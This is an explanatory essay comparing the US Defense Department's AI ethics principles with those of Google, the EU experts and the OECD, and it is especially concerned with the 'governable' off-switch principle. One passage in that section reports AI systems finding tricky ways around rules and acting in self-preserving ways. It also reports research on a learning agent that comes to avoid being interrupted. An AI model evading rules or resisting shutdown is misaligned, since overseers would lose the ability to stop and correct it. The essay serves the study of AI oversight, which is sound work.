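# The Pentagon's AI ethics principles compared with those of Google, the OECD and the EU

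## The four documents, their authors and their force

AI ethics principles are short lists of commitments about how an organisation will build and use artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) has had such a list since February 2020. It commits the department to AI that is responsible (people stay answerable for the systems), equitable (the department works against unintended bias), traceable (staff understand how the systems work), reliable (engineers test the systems for defined uses) and governable (staff can shut the systems off if they act in unintended ways). The list covers both combat and office software.

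The Pentagon issued its AI ethics principles after many other organizations had published theirs. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a forum of 38 countries that includes the United States, followed with its AI Principles a month later. None of the four texts is a law, but they differ in how loosely they bind and in their starting points.

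### How the Pentagon got its list

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers to the Defense Department's leaders, approved its *AI Principles* on 31 October 2019 after a 15-month study. Its chair at the time was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to the supporting document to *AI Principles*, the department asked for the study in July 2018, and Schmidt assigned it to the board's science and technology subcommittee. The subcommittee's members did the writing with Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board for the project.

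The board held three expert roundtables in early 2019, at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It planned to pair each with a session where any member of the public could speak, but could not hold the one at Harvard. Federal advisory committees must announce public meetings in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and a government shutdown had closed the Register's office at the time. In all, more than 100 experts from inside and outside the department gave their views, and the public submitted almost 200 pages of comments.

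The guests included Yann LeCun of Facebook; Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI; a retired general; an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross; and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Those who took part did not necessarily endorse the result. According to CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, board member Michael McQuade said that the people consulted included some who think there is no ethical use of AI at all.

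Other parts of the process were less public. A working group from about 25 defence organisations, with officials from partner countries, met every month. The Defense Innovation Board tested the principles in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, where participants looked for weaknesses. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians, as future users of these systems, then questioned the draft closely. The board credits them with pointing out operational problems that the principles might make worse, and with helping it find wording that would not compromise "mission effectiveness".

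The board's principles were advice to the department, which could accept, change or reject them. "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy," Schmidt said at the October meeting, according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*. He added that he did not know how the department would respond. The board also made twelve recommendations for carrying out the principles. The first was to formalise them through official policy so that they would last. Another was to sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that it could adopt mature, low-risk tools faster and scrutinise the rest more closely.

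The department responded within four months. On 24 February 2020 Dana Deasy, its chief information officer, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, briefed reporters on the adoption of the principles. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had kept the board's five headings, but the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* shows that the sentence under each had changed.

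Adoption turned the list from advice into policy, at least inside the department. The announcement names no penalty for a breach and no body responsible for detecting one. In practice, the force of the principles depends on what the department writes into its directives, contracts and test procedures. A later secretary can also revise or reinterpret the principles, and the department's AI strategy of January 2026 is already relevant to how it applies them.

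### Google, the EU experts and the OECD

Google's principles followed a dispute over its work as a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse huge amounts of military surveillance footage, much of it from drones. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop the work, arguing that the technology would assist military surveillance and might contribute to killing. Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles on 7 June 2018.

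The Pentagon made its request to the Defense Innovation Board a month later. The timing may be a coincidence, but one reason the board gave for having principles was the chance to rebuild the department's ties with universities and private companies, which it thought had faltered over the previous thirty years.

Google set seven objectives for its AI, which should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be made available only for uses that fit the other six. A second list named four kinds of application the company would not pursue, including weapons, though Pichai promised in his post that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. Google called the objectives "concrete standards" that would govern its research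 and affect its business decisions, but the company wrote them, judges its own compliance and can change them at will. By April 2024 its principles page included a warning that the list of excluded applications "may evolve", and in February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a revised set.

The EU guidelines went through a more public drafting. The High-Level Expert Group on AI put out a first draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and to get there a system should meet seven requirements:

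- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed choices and step in
- technical robustness and safety, with a fallback for when things fail
- privacy, and sound management of data
- transparency, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, with access for people with disabilities
- the well-being of society and the environment
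- accountability, through audits and a way to seek redress

The group added a checklist that developers can use to test their own systems. After a trial that ran until December 2019, the group issued the final version in July 2020.

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day as the guidelines, states explicitly that they are non-binding and create no new legal obligations. It adds that much existing EU law already covers the same subjects. A firm that disregards the privacy requirement, for example, may well be breaking the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The group's work also contributed to later lawmaking. The Commission describes its February 2020 White Paper on AI as largely inspired by that work, and the binding AI Act followed in 2024, though it excludes military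 systems.

The OECD text has the most governments behind it. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers of the member countries then adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles, in their present form, call for:

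- inclusive growth, sustainable development and human well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations concern what governments should do in their own policy, for instance in research funding and in helping workers whose jobs change.

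An OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, though the organisation expects governments that adhere to it to do their best. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. In April 2024 the Commission had told EU governments that it intended to declare the EU's adherence to the revised text, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

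The OECD text has an awkward status for the Pentagon. The United States is an OECD member and had already accepted the organisation's AI principles before the board finished the Pentagon's. The OECD addresses its principles to all "AI actors", a term that covers any organisation that deploys or operates AI and, read literally, includes an air force. But the Recommendation does not mention armed forces or weapons, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a considered position on war.

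| Text | Author | Addressee | Legal force | Scope | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: five principles | Defense Innovation Board (draft), Department of Defense (final wording) | The department and its personnel | Draft: advice only. Adopted text: internal policy | Military, in combat and outside it | February 2020, on adoption |
| Google: seven objectives | Google | The company itself | Voluntary company policy | Civil, plus military work other than weapons (2018 text) | February 2025 |
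| EU guidelines: seven requirements | High-Level Expert Group of the European Commission | Developers, suppliers and users of AI in the EU market | Non-binding guidance | All settings and industries, with the civil market in view | Checklist July 2020; guidelines unchanged since April 2019 |
| OECD: five principles | OECD Council | Adhering governments and all "AI actors" | Political commitment, not binding in law | General, with no mention of military use | May 2024 |

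### What each list builds on

The Defense Innovation Board had access to the other three texts. It printed as an appendix a survey of existing lists by Roff and her colleagues, which includes those of the OECD, the European Commission and Google. The board considered the closest text to its own to be a United Nations expert group's guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, though these covered only weapons. It believed that no other military had published an ethical approach to AI in general. It also cited a study from ETH Zurich, which found that ethics lists around the world share words such as transparency and responsibility but disagree substantially about what they mean. Much of that disagreement stems from each author's assumptions.

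The Pentagon takes as given the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. For the United States, this law consists of treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary law, which is what states consistently do because they think the law obliges them to. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids suffering and destruction that a legitimate military purpose does not need.

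Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, ranks below that. It is the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapon systems, meaning weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The board added that autonomy and AI are different things. The Pave Tiger, an unmanned aircraft built in the early 1980s to attack radars, would have counted as an autonomous weapon under the directive even though it contained no AI. The directive therefore applies to some weapons that the five principles do not cover, while much of the software under the principles is unrelated to weapons.

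The Defense Innovation Board wanted its principles to "nest" inside this framework, alongside the US Constitution and the statutes that govern the armed forces. The principles contain no rule on whom a soldier may kill or with what weapon, because the board regarded those questions as settled elsewhere and addressed only what AI adds. The board also said openly that it did not intend to restrict the department's capabilities.

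The Pentagon's reliance on existing law works best for the use of force, where that law is most extensive. The department has less law to draw on outside combat, where the Defense Innovation Board concedes that it has no formalised ethics framework and relies on general values such as duty, integrity and honour. Yet most military AI is used for non-combat work such as logistics, maintenance, personnel and medical care. The board observed that the department holds its people's health records, finances and travel histories, and that these people need privacy protection even more than the staff of other organisations. None of its five principles mentions privacy, although the other three documents all do.

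The EU experts also relied on existing law. The European Commission bases the guidelines on the EU's founding values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets out the civil, political, economic and social rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are meant to protect people affected by an AI system, who should keep control of their own data and have a way to seek redress. In the law of war, the corresponding person is a civilian near a target, whose protection has to be weighed against military advantage. The Commission also hoped that a reputation for ethical AI would give European companies a competitive edge.

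The OECD's Recommendation reflects its role as an economic organisation. Its preamble refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's development goals, but treats trust largely as a condition for the spread of AI. The OECD wanted a stable policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". The drafters saw little tension between shared democratic values and growth, which appear together in the text.

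Google started from the ordinary business decision of what to sell. It said it would go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. When judging a possible use, it would consider how close the technology was to a harmful purpose, whether others already offered the same thing, how widely people would use it, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something to order. The last factor matters a good deal for military customers, who buy both general tools and custom systems.

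The documents also differ on what should happen when two principles conflict. The OECD says its five principles are complementary and should be considered as a whole. The European Commission accepts that trade-offs are often unavoidable and wants developers to handle them methodically and account for them. The Defense Innovation Board goes further and allows some of its principles to override others, depending on context. A military would probably want that flexibility. The board noted that the department tries to make its systems consistent and predictable, but that an AI system may do better against an enemy by being unpredictable.

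## Responsibility, bias, traceability and reliability, clause by clause

The Defense Innovation Board describes two surveys of existing AI ethics principles in an appendix to its supporting document. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, published in September 2019 by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena at ETH Zurich, found that 84 documents from governments and other bodies converge on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts principles by theme. Its final version, published in January 2020, covers 36 documents. The board had an earlier version with nine themes, which overlap heavily with the ETH list and add human rights, human control of technology and professional responsibility.

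The Pentagon adopted its text in February 2020, too late for either survey to count it, and the ETH team published eight weeks before the board approved its draft. The Pentagon's responsible, equitable and traceable principles match responsibility, fairness and transparency on the ETH list fairly well. Its reliable and governable principles partly cover avoiding harm, but none of its principles corresponds to privacy.

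Shared headings are weak evidence of shared commitments. The board wondered whether the common vocabulary came from "terminological bandwagoning" or "mere self-interest". In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, Probasco and Curlee (2023) compared national guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and found that even these close allies define the same words differently. All five governments adhere to the OECD principles, but in their guidance they differ on who should answer for harm, who should receive an explanation and what counts as private, and only the United Kingdom tells developers to keep as little private information as possible.

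The two CSET researchers think these differences, though matters of detail, will cause trouble once governments base regulations on the definitions. They took the American definitions from an executive order and White House budget office guidance, so their findings apply to the Pentagon's list only by analogy, and the comparison has to start from the wording.

### Responsible

The board wanted human beings to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and to stay responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI systems, and for the systems' outcomes. When the Department of Defense adopted the principle, it replaced "human beings" with "DOD personnel", required care as well as judgment, and dropped the responsibility for outcomes. It also changed "should" to "will" in this principle and the rest of the list.

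Removing "outcomes" could matter. Someone responsible for using a system would normally answer for much of what results, but the board had made this explicit, and in its announcement the department gave no reason for the cut. "DOD personnel" is also narrower than "human beings" and, on an ordinary reading, excludes the employees of contractors, who build many of the systems.

The Defense Innovation Board starts from the premise that AI systems are tools with no legal or moral agency, so that only people can be responsible for them. It divides that responsibility into three layers:

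- Before hostilities, the people with authority over design, purchasing, testing and training answer for the system. Their authorities often overlap, and the board wanted suppliers, programme managers and leaders to sort out who owns what from the outset. Too often, it thought, people trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong.
- During hostilities, commanders and operators answer for their decisions under the law of war and their rules of engagement. They need a clear chain of command, relevant training and enough information about how the system behaves.
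- After hostilities, the department can hold its own people to account for violations of the law of war or of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Under international law, the United States as a state is responsible for wrongful acts by its military.

The board likens a commander's decision to use an AI system to giving consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. Being informed is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The board expects that as systems rely more on machine learning, people will find it harder to tell when one is failing or working outside its intended use.

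The US government protects some defence suppliers from liability for harm to third parties. The board feared that this might encourage riskier development, but it only suggested that the department consider the effect. The three-layer scheme also largely leaves out software unrelated to combat, since two of its layers concern hostilities.

The board deliberately kept the word "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09. Responding to critics who found the word too vague, the US delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons argued in 2016 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. It said the right level depends on the weapon's function, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are and the mission, and that engineers keep changing what is possible. The board extended this argument to software for personnel, healthcare and logistics, where the stakes vary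 even more.

This is a good argument against a uniform rule, but it does not explain why the principle sets no minimum. The board comes closest to setting a minimum in its discussion of force, where it says decision makers need real options to use less force or none.

The civilian texts are hardly stricter. Google promised "appropriate human direction and control", and the OECD makes accountability depend on an organisation's role, the context and the state of the art. The EU guidelines, as the European Commission summarises them, do cover the outcomes of AI systems as well as the systems themselves, and call for audits, especially in critical applications.

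A larger difference is whom an organisation answers to. Google promised opportunities for feedback and appeal under the heading "Be accountable to people". In the board's scheme, personnel answer to the department and the United States answers under international law, but the person harmed has no direct part in either process.

### Equitable

The board's text commits the department to deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias in combat and non-combat systems that would inadvertently harm people. The Department of Defense shortened this to a promise to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". "Minimize" is weaker than "avoid", though perhaps more realistic, because the board thought that every system contains some bias from its designers' choice of data and measures. The department also cut all mention of people and harm, which on paper widened the principle to include bias that hurts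 nobody.

AI researchers usually call this subject fairness. The Defense Innovation Board avoided the word because of a Defense Department mantra that fights should not be fair. US forces seek an unfair advantage to deter adversaries from fighting. The objection is mostly about vocabulary, and the board uses "fairness" in its own explanation.

A more serious problem with "fair" is that its definitions can conflict. Probasco and Curlee recall a 2016 dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over an algorithm that supported bail and sentencing decisions. Some people thought the algorithm would be fair if it predicted outcomes equally well across races, and others thought it would be fair if it made errors equally across races, but it was mathematically impossible for it to do both.

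The board also argued that some bias is desirable. It wanted targeting systems to be biased towards hitting enemy combatants and against harming civilians. Bias here means that designers give some factors more weight than others.

Because the department already intends to harm adversaries where law and ethics allow, the board expected the principle to matter more outside combat. It cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho's Medicaid programme, which had used an automated formula to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not shown recipients the formula, which had flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different groups. The judge found that the programme had arbitrarily deprived people of their property rights. The board was unsure whether the formula counted as AI, but it expected military personnel software to draw on the same kind of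 historical records.

The board's reasoning about combat is incomplete because it deals only with harm the department intends. A target-recognition model that mistook farm tools for rifles more often in one region than in another would endanger people nobody meant to attack, and the principle is supposed to address that kind of unintended bias.

The civilian organisations object to "unfair" bias, while the Pentagon objects to "unintended" bias. Google lists the characteristics it is concerned about, including race, gender, income, sexual orientation and religious belief, and concedes that fair and unfair bias are not always easy to tell apart. The EU experts warn against marginalising vulnerable groups, and the OECD includes equality, social justice and labour rights in its principles.

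A deliberate preference that treats a group unjustly would fail a test of fairness, which depends on what a system does to people. It would pass a test of intention, which depends on what the designers wanted, unless some other rule forbade it. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* recommended aligning the principle with "managing bias", a term from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

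### Traceable

The department's traceability principle improved on the board's draft. The board had asked for an engineering discipline advanced enough that "technical experts" would understand the department's AI, with auditable methods, data sources and design records. The Department of Defense applied the principle to the AI capabilities themselves and required "relevant personnel", not just technical experts, to understand them. This matters because a department can employ excellent engineers and still give operators a system they do not understand, and the board's own account of responsibility depends on informed commanders.

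The Defense Innovation Board states in a footnote that it chose the word "traceable" to align with the OECD principles. This is only partly convincing, because traceability in the 2019 OECD text is just a sub-clause under robustness, security and safety. Under it, organisations should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse a system's results and respond to inquiries. The board did ask for similar records.

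The OECD has a separate principle on transparency and explainability, and the board took over little of it. Under that principle, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Those affected should be able to understand the outcome, and those harmed should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The EU experts want explanations that suit the person concerned, and Google promised "relevant explanations", while the Pentagon requires only that its own staff understand its AI systems.

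Secrecy accounts for part of this. An air force cannot explain its targeting software to the enemy, and the board points out that disclosing classified information could gravely damage national security. The argument for secrecy is much weaker when a soldier's career depends on a score produced by software.

In its 2024 revision, the OECD moved traceability to the accountability principle. This brings its position closer to that of the board, which wanted logs of who uses a system and for what purpose, partly to reinforce responsibility. The OECD also weakened its provision on plain information about data and logic, which now applies "where feasible and useful".

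The board described how traceability could work. While building a system, developers could fill in datasheets, which record where data came from, whom it covers, how people cleaned and labelled it and what uses it suits. Once the system is running, the department could periodically test it with hypothetical cases to check for bias or changes in behaviour. It could also review the system's record after a mission, though small devices in the field may lack room to store the data.

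CSET considers "responsible" and "traceable" the only two principles unique to the department's context, and recommends keeping the department's definitions of both. Its view of "traceable" is hard to reconcile with the board's statement that it took that principle from an international civilian text. CSET also recommends that the department adopt separate NIST terms for transparency, explainability and interpretability, which suggests that CSET did not think traceability covered them.

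### Reliable

The board wanted each system to have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and wanted the department to test its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life. A domain of use is the set of tasks and conditions that engineers designed the system for. An image classifier trained on footage of deserts, for example, may produce worthless results in a forest, however well it scored in tests.

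The Department of Defense replaced "domain of use" with "uses" and "robustness" with "effectiveness". The first change may be harmless, although "domain" draws attention to surroundings as well as purposes. The second is more puzzling, because robustness means that a system not only does its job but keeps doing it when conditions change or someone tries to deceive it. The change also removed a word that the civilian texts from the EU experts and the OECD both use in their headings.

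Testing across the life cycle is necessary because software changes after delivery. Engineers normally verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it does what users need. The Defense Innovation Board admits that these methods are insufficient for some machine learning systems, particularly those that keep learning in use. Even if engineers freeze a model before deployment, updating it with new data can effectively produce a new model that needs testing again. For predictive models, there may be no correct answer to check a result against. Where many systems interact, the board says adequate testing "may in fact be impossible".

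In 2019 the department lacked tools for validating machine learning models, according to the board's appendix on testing. The board also wanted the level of assurance to match the risk, with the most where lives are at stake and perhaps none where a failure would not threaten anyone's life, well-being or property. That is sensible, but the adopted principle makes no such exception.

The OECD expects systems to work appropriately in a wider range of conditions than the Pentagon does, including normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The Pentagon promises to test systems only within their defined uses, and the board relied on the governable principle to deal with systems that operate outside them. The EU experts want a fallback plan and results that others can reproduce. Google makes the most cautious promise, which is to test in constrained environments and monitor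 systems after deployment "in appropriate cases".

### What the five principles leave out

The board's supporting document covers several subjects that the five principles omit:

| Subject | Google's principles | EU guidelines | OECD principles (2019) | Board's supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A separate principle, with notice and consent | A separate requirement, with data governance | Among the rights to respect | Safeguards for personnel; existing US law for outsiders' data |
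| Redress | Opportunities for appeal | Accessible redress | People harmed can challenge an outcome | A way for personnel to dispute evaluations |
| Fundamental rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes human rights | AI should foster these rights | Respect for human rights throughout a system's life | Existing commitments of the department |
| Social and environmental benefit | Social benefit | Both, with future generations in view | Both | No equivalent principle; the mission is to deter war and protect the country |

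The Defense Innovation Board could point to existing law to explain what its principles omit. For fundamental rights this is a fair answer, since the Constitution and treaties bind the department whether or not an AI policy repeats them. The absence of a social benefit principle is also unsurprising, because others set a defence ministry's mission, while a company can choose its markets.

The answer is less satisfactory for privacy and redress. The board regarded privacy as one aspect of equitable treatment and wanted limits on how long the department keeps personal data. But it expected less privacy for personnel than for other people, reasoning that many of them consent to data collection through security clearance forms and their jobs. It recommended redress only for personnel. The five sentences the department adopted include neither the privacy safeguards nor redress. Adopting NIST's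 term "privacy-enhanced", as CSET proposed, would fill the privacy gap.

### A promotion model under the four texts

The Defense Innovation Board describes a case in which an armed service uses machine learning to select people for promotion. The service's leaders hope to make better choices than in the past, but the model learns from biased historical records and may reproduce their bias. Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental recruiting model that favoured men, apparently because most of the applications in its ten years of training data came from men. Suppose the military model also gives women lower scores, and a selection panel passes over a female officer.

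The equitable principle applies most directly, because nobody intended the bias and the department must try to minimise unintended bias. Hiding officers' sex from the model might not be enough. The board notes that leaving out demographic information can help to treat similar cases alike, but that protected groups sometimes need separate consideration. The principle would not prevent the service from deliberately adjusting the scores to correct the pattern, because that bias would be intended.

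Traceability would help staff find the cause, since a datasheet would show whom past panels had promoted. Under the reliable principle, the service would have to define what the model is for, such as ranking majors for promotion but not deciding whom to dismiss. Testing would be difficult because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed in the higher rank. The responsible principle requires the panel to use judgment and care instead of simply accepting the score.

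Google could supply such a model without breaking its 2018 principles, because the company named military recruitment as work it would continue. The principles would require Google to try to avoid unjust effects on women and to design the system with suitable explanations and opportunities for appeal. The military service would decide whether to act on an appeal.

Under the EU guidelines, auditors could examine the data and the algorithm, and the officer would receive an explanation suited to her and a way to seek redress. Throughout the system's life, the service should also involve the people affected. The OECD text fits the case particularly well because it mentions the workplace. Under it, the officer should learn that a model played a part in the decision, understand the result and be able to challenge it.

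The Pentagon's five principles give her none of this. The board recommended a way for personnel to dispute evaluations by such tools, but only in its supporting document. Under the adopted text, she could ask whether the department had tried to reduce bias in the model, but nobody would have to answer her.

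## The governable principle and the limits on military use

The governable principle is about AI systems that go wrong in use, despite the testing that the reliable principle requires. Engineers should build a system to perform its intended function and to detect and avoid unintended effects. If it still behaves in unintended ways, there should be a way to disengage it (take it out of the task) or deactivate it (switch it off).

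The first part of the principle, that a system should do what it was designed to do, sets the standard for the other two, because the principle defines misbehaviour by what the designers intended. If they intended something reckless, a system that did it would comply.

### From the board's text to the adopted text

The Department of Defense kept the structure of the board's governable principle but removed most of the detail. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the adopted list as "just about identical" to the board's, which overstates the similarity for this principle.

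| Element | Board's text (October 2019) | Adopted text (February 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What to avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what stops the system | "human or automated" | Not specified |
| When to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Dropping "human or automated" did not remove a guarantee of human control, because a system that only software could shut off would have met the board's wording. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*, board member Danny Hillis called for a reliable off switch that either a human operator or an automatic mechanism could trigger. The board accepted that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time, given the number of interactions and the time and cost involved. The adopted text leaves out the board's open admission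 that people may be too slow and that software may have to shut a system down.

The loss of "escalatory" matters more because it was the only word in the five principles that referred to a danger specific to conflict between armed forces. "Unintended behavior" still includes escalation, so the department must still guard against it. But engineers and testers work from the adopted text, which gives them no particular reason to simulate an encounter with an enemy's AI. The department's announcement does not explain the cut.

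The change from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" makes the duty broader and vaguer. The Defense Innovation Board had already used "harm" broadly here, to include damage to the department's infrastructure, communications and ability to make decisions. "Consequences" also covers harmless or welcome surprises. Nobody can design a system to avoid all of these, so in practice engineers have to decide which ones to avoid.

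### Why the board wanted an off switch

The Defense Innovation Board worried that AI systems on two sides of a crisis could react to each other so quickly that the exchange would be over before anyone had thought of an "off-ramp". Off-ramps are usually political or diplomatic steps that ease tension, and leaders need time to devise and communicate them. The board expected this problem more from digital systems than from physical ones. Board member Milo Medin, then a Google vice president, similarly told Federal News Network that the scope of an action is harder to limit in cyber operations, and that linked systems can have effects that people do not easily understand.

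The board modelled its remedy on stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices reach a preset threshold. As military equivalents, it suggested limiting the type or amount of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorisation for some operations.

A halt on an exchange stops all the traders at once, so nobody gains by trading through it. A military circuit breaker stops only one side, and the enemy can attack during the pause or even learn to trigger it. Commanders will therefore want a high threshold, and the principle offers no guidance on where to set it. Separation between systems and limits on force are less exposed to this problem because they apply all the time.

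The most extreme case appears in one of the board's footnotes. In 2019 two scholars associated with the US Air Force proposed an AI-based nuclear command system similar to Perimeter, Russia's "dead hand", which is meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack has killed the leadership. Lieutenant General Shanahan and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, both said they personally opposed deploying such systems. The board recorded their view but did not prohibit these systems in its principles.

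Hillis also said that AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules", and that some of their behaviour was "kind of self-preserving". He considered this one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI. Medin proposed a separate supervisor, such as a dedicated processor, to block actions the main system must never take. The supervisor would not rely on the judgement of the software it supervises, but someone would have to specify the forbidden actions in advance, and the board expected AI systems to fail in surprising ways.

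Stopping a system that learns poses another problem, because the system may learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which the board cites, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. This reduces what the robot earns outdoors, so it may develop an unintended preference for staying indoors. They proved that some learning algorithms are immune to this distortion and that others can be modified to resist it. Their proofs do not address whether the order to stop will reach the system, which it may not if the enemy has jammed the radio link.

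The board also wanted AI systems in high-risk, less mature applications to detect when they are operating outside their intended use, and then to ask an operator for guidance or halt. This would cover a broken link if the system detected it.

The Defense Innovation Board declined to require that every AI system be possible to shut down completely. It explained in a footnote that the Defense Department may already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, the board conceded that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

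This argument from equal treatment is weak for the systems that matter most. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but the gunner has made all the decisions before firing. An AI-guided drone that circles for an hour is still choosing among vehicles after launch, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher standard. The argument works better for a missile in its last seconds of flight, where requiring a way to recall it might rule out a weapon that is no less predictable than a shell.

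The board's explanation ends with a rule that is stricter than the principle itself and has no equivalent in the adopted text. If deploying a system to its full extent may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the department "should not use that system".

### How the other texts provide for stopping a system

Google's promise of "appropriate human direction and control" establishes who is in charge, but it does not commit the company to building a way to stop a system.

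The EU experts went into more detail. They distinguished a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision the system makes; a human on the loop, who can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation; and a human in command, who oversees its overall effects and decides when to use it, or whether to use it at all. Much like the board, they thought that having a human in the loop was often neither possible nor desirable. To compensate, they said that the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. In their checklist, they ask developers whether there is a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and in the 2019 version they also ask whether the procedure ends the process entirely, ends part of it or hands control to a person. The Pentagon's principle does not require anyone to answer that last question,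 although the answer is important for an aircraft in flight.

The OECD's 2019 text had no clause on shutting systems down. The 2024 revision added one, under which mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The Pentagon had adopted such a clause four years earlier. The OECD's is broader, because it applies when harm is only a risk and because "undesired" behaviour can include behaviour that the designers intended but others do not want.

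In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for responsible military use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO very probably modelled its governability principle on the Pentagon's, which it follows closely, down to the phrase "disengagement or deactivation". It added a requirement for "appropriate human-machine interaction". It also made lawfulness a separate principle, whereas the Pentagon takes it for granted.

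The Pentagon is thus not the only organization to propose an off switch, but the board had a distinctive reason for wanting one. It feared that machines might escalate a conflict faster than people could stop them. The department brought its wording closer to a general rule of software safety when it cut "escalatory".

### What each text forbids

Of the four organisations, only Google ever ruled out weapons. In 2018, after employees protested over Project Maven, it pledged not to pursue weapons, or any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to contribute directly to injuring them. It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

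The weapons pledge was open to interpretation because software can have several purposes, and a company can usually describe the main one as something other than injury. Google had defended its Maven software by saying that it flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. By that account, the pledge might not have excluded Maven, the project that prompted it.

Google removed all four exclusions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.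 Google has therefore moved close to the Pentagon's position, in which the law determines which military uses are acceptable.

In their guidelines, the EU experts called lethal autonomous weapons a critical concern. They feared an uncontrollable arms race and military settings in which people had given up almost all control. They also supported a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for international negotiations on a binding ban. But none of their seven requirements prohibits such weapons.

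The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The legislators reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. If a police force takes over a military system, the act applies to that use because the system no longer serves exclusively exempt purposes.

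The OECD did not add a rule on weapons when it revised its principles in 2024. An adhering government could try to derive one from the commitment to human rights, but little in the text would support this.

The Pentagon's five principles do not forbid any weapon either, because the Defense Innovation Board left that to the law of war. The department would check any weapon containing AI against existing legal requirements, and commanders would have to take feasible precautions to protect civilians and decide in good faith based on the information they have. These rules limit weapons and commanders but do not require engineers to include an off switch, which the governable principle adds.

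### Directive 3000.09 and the bills in Congress

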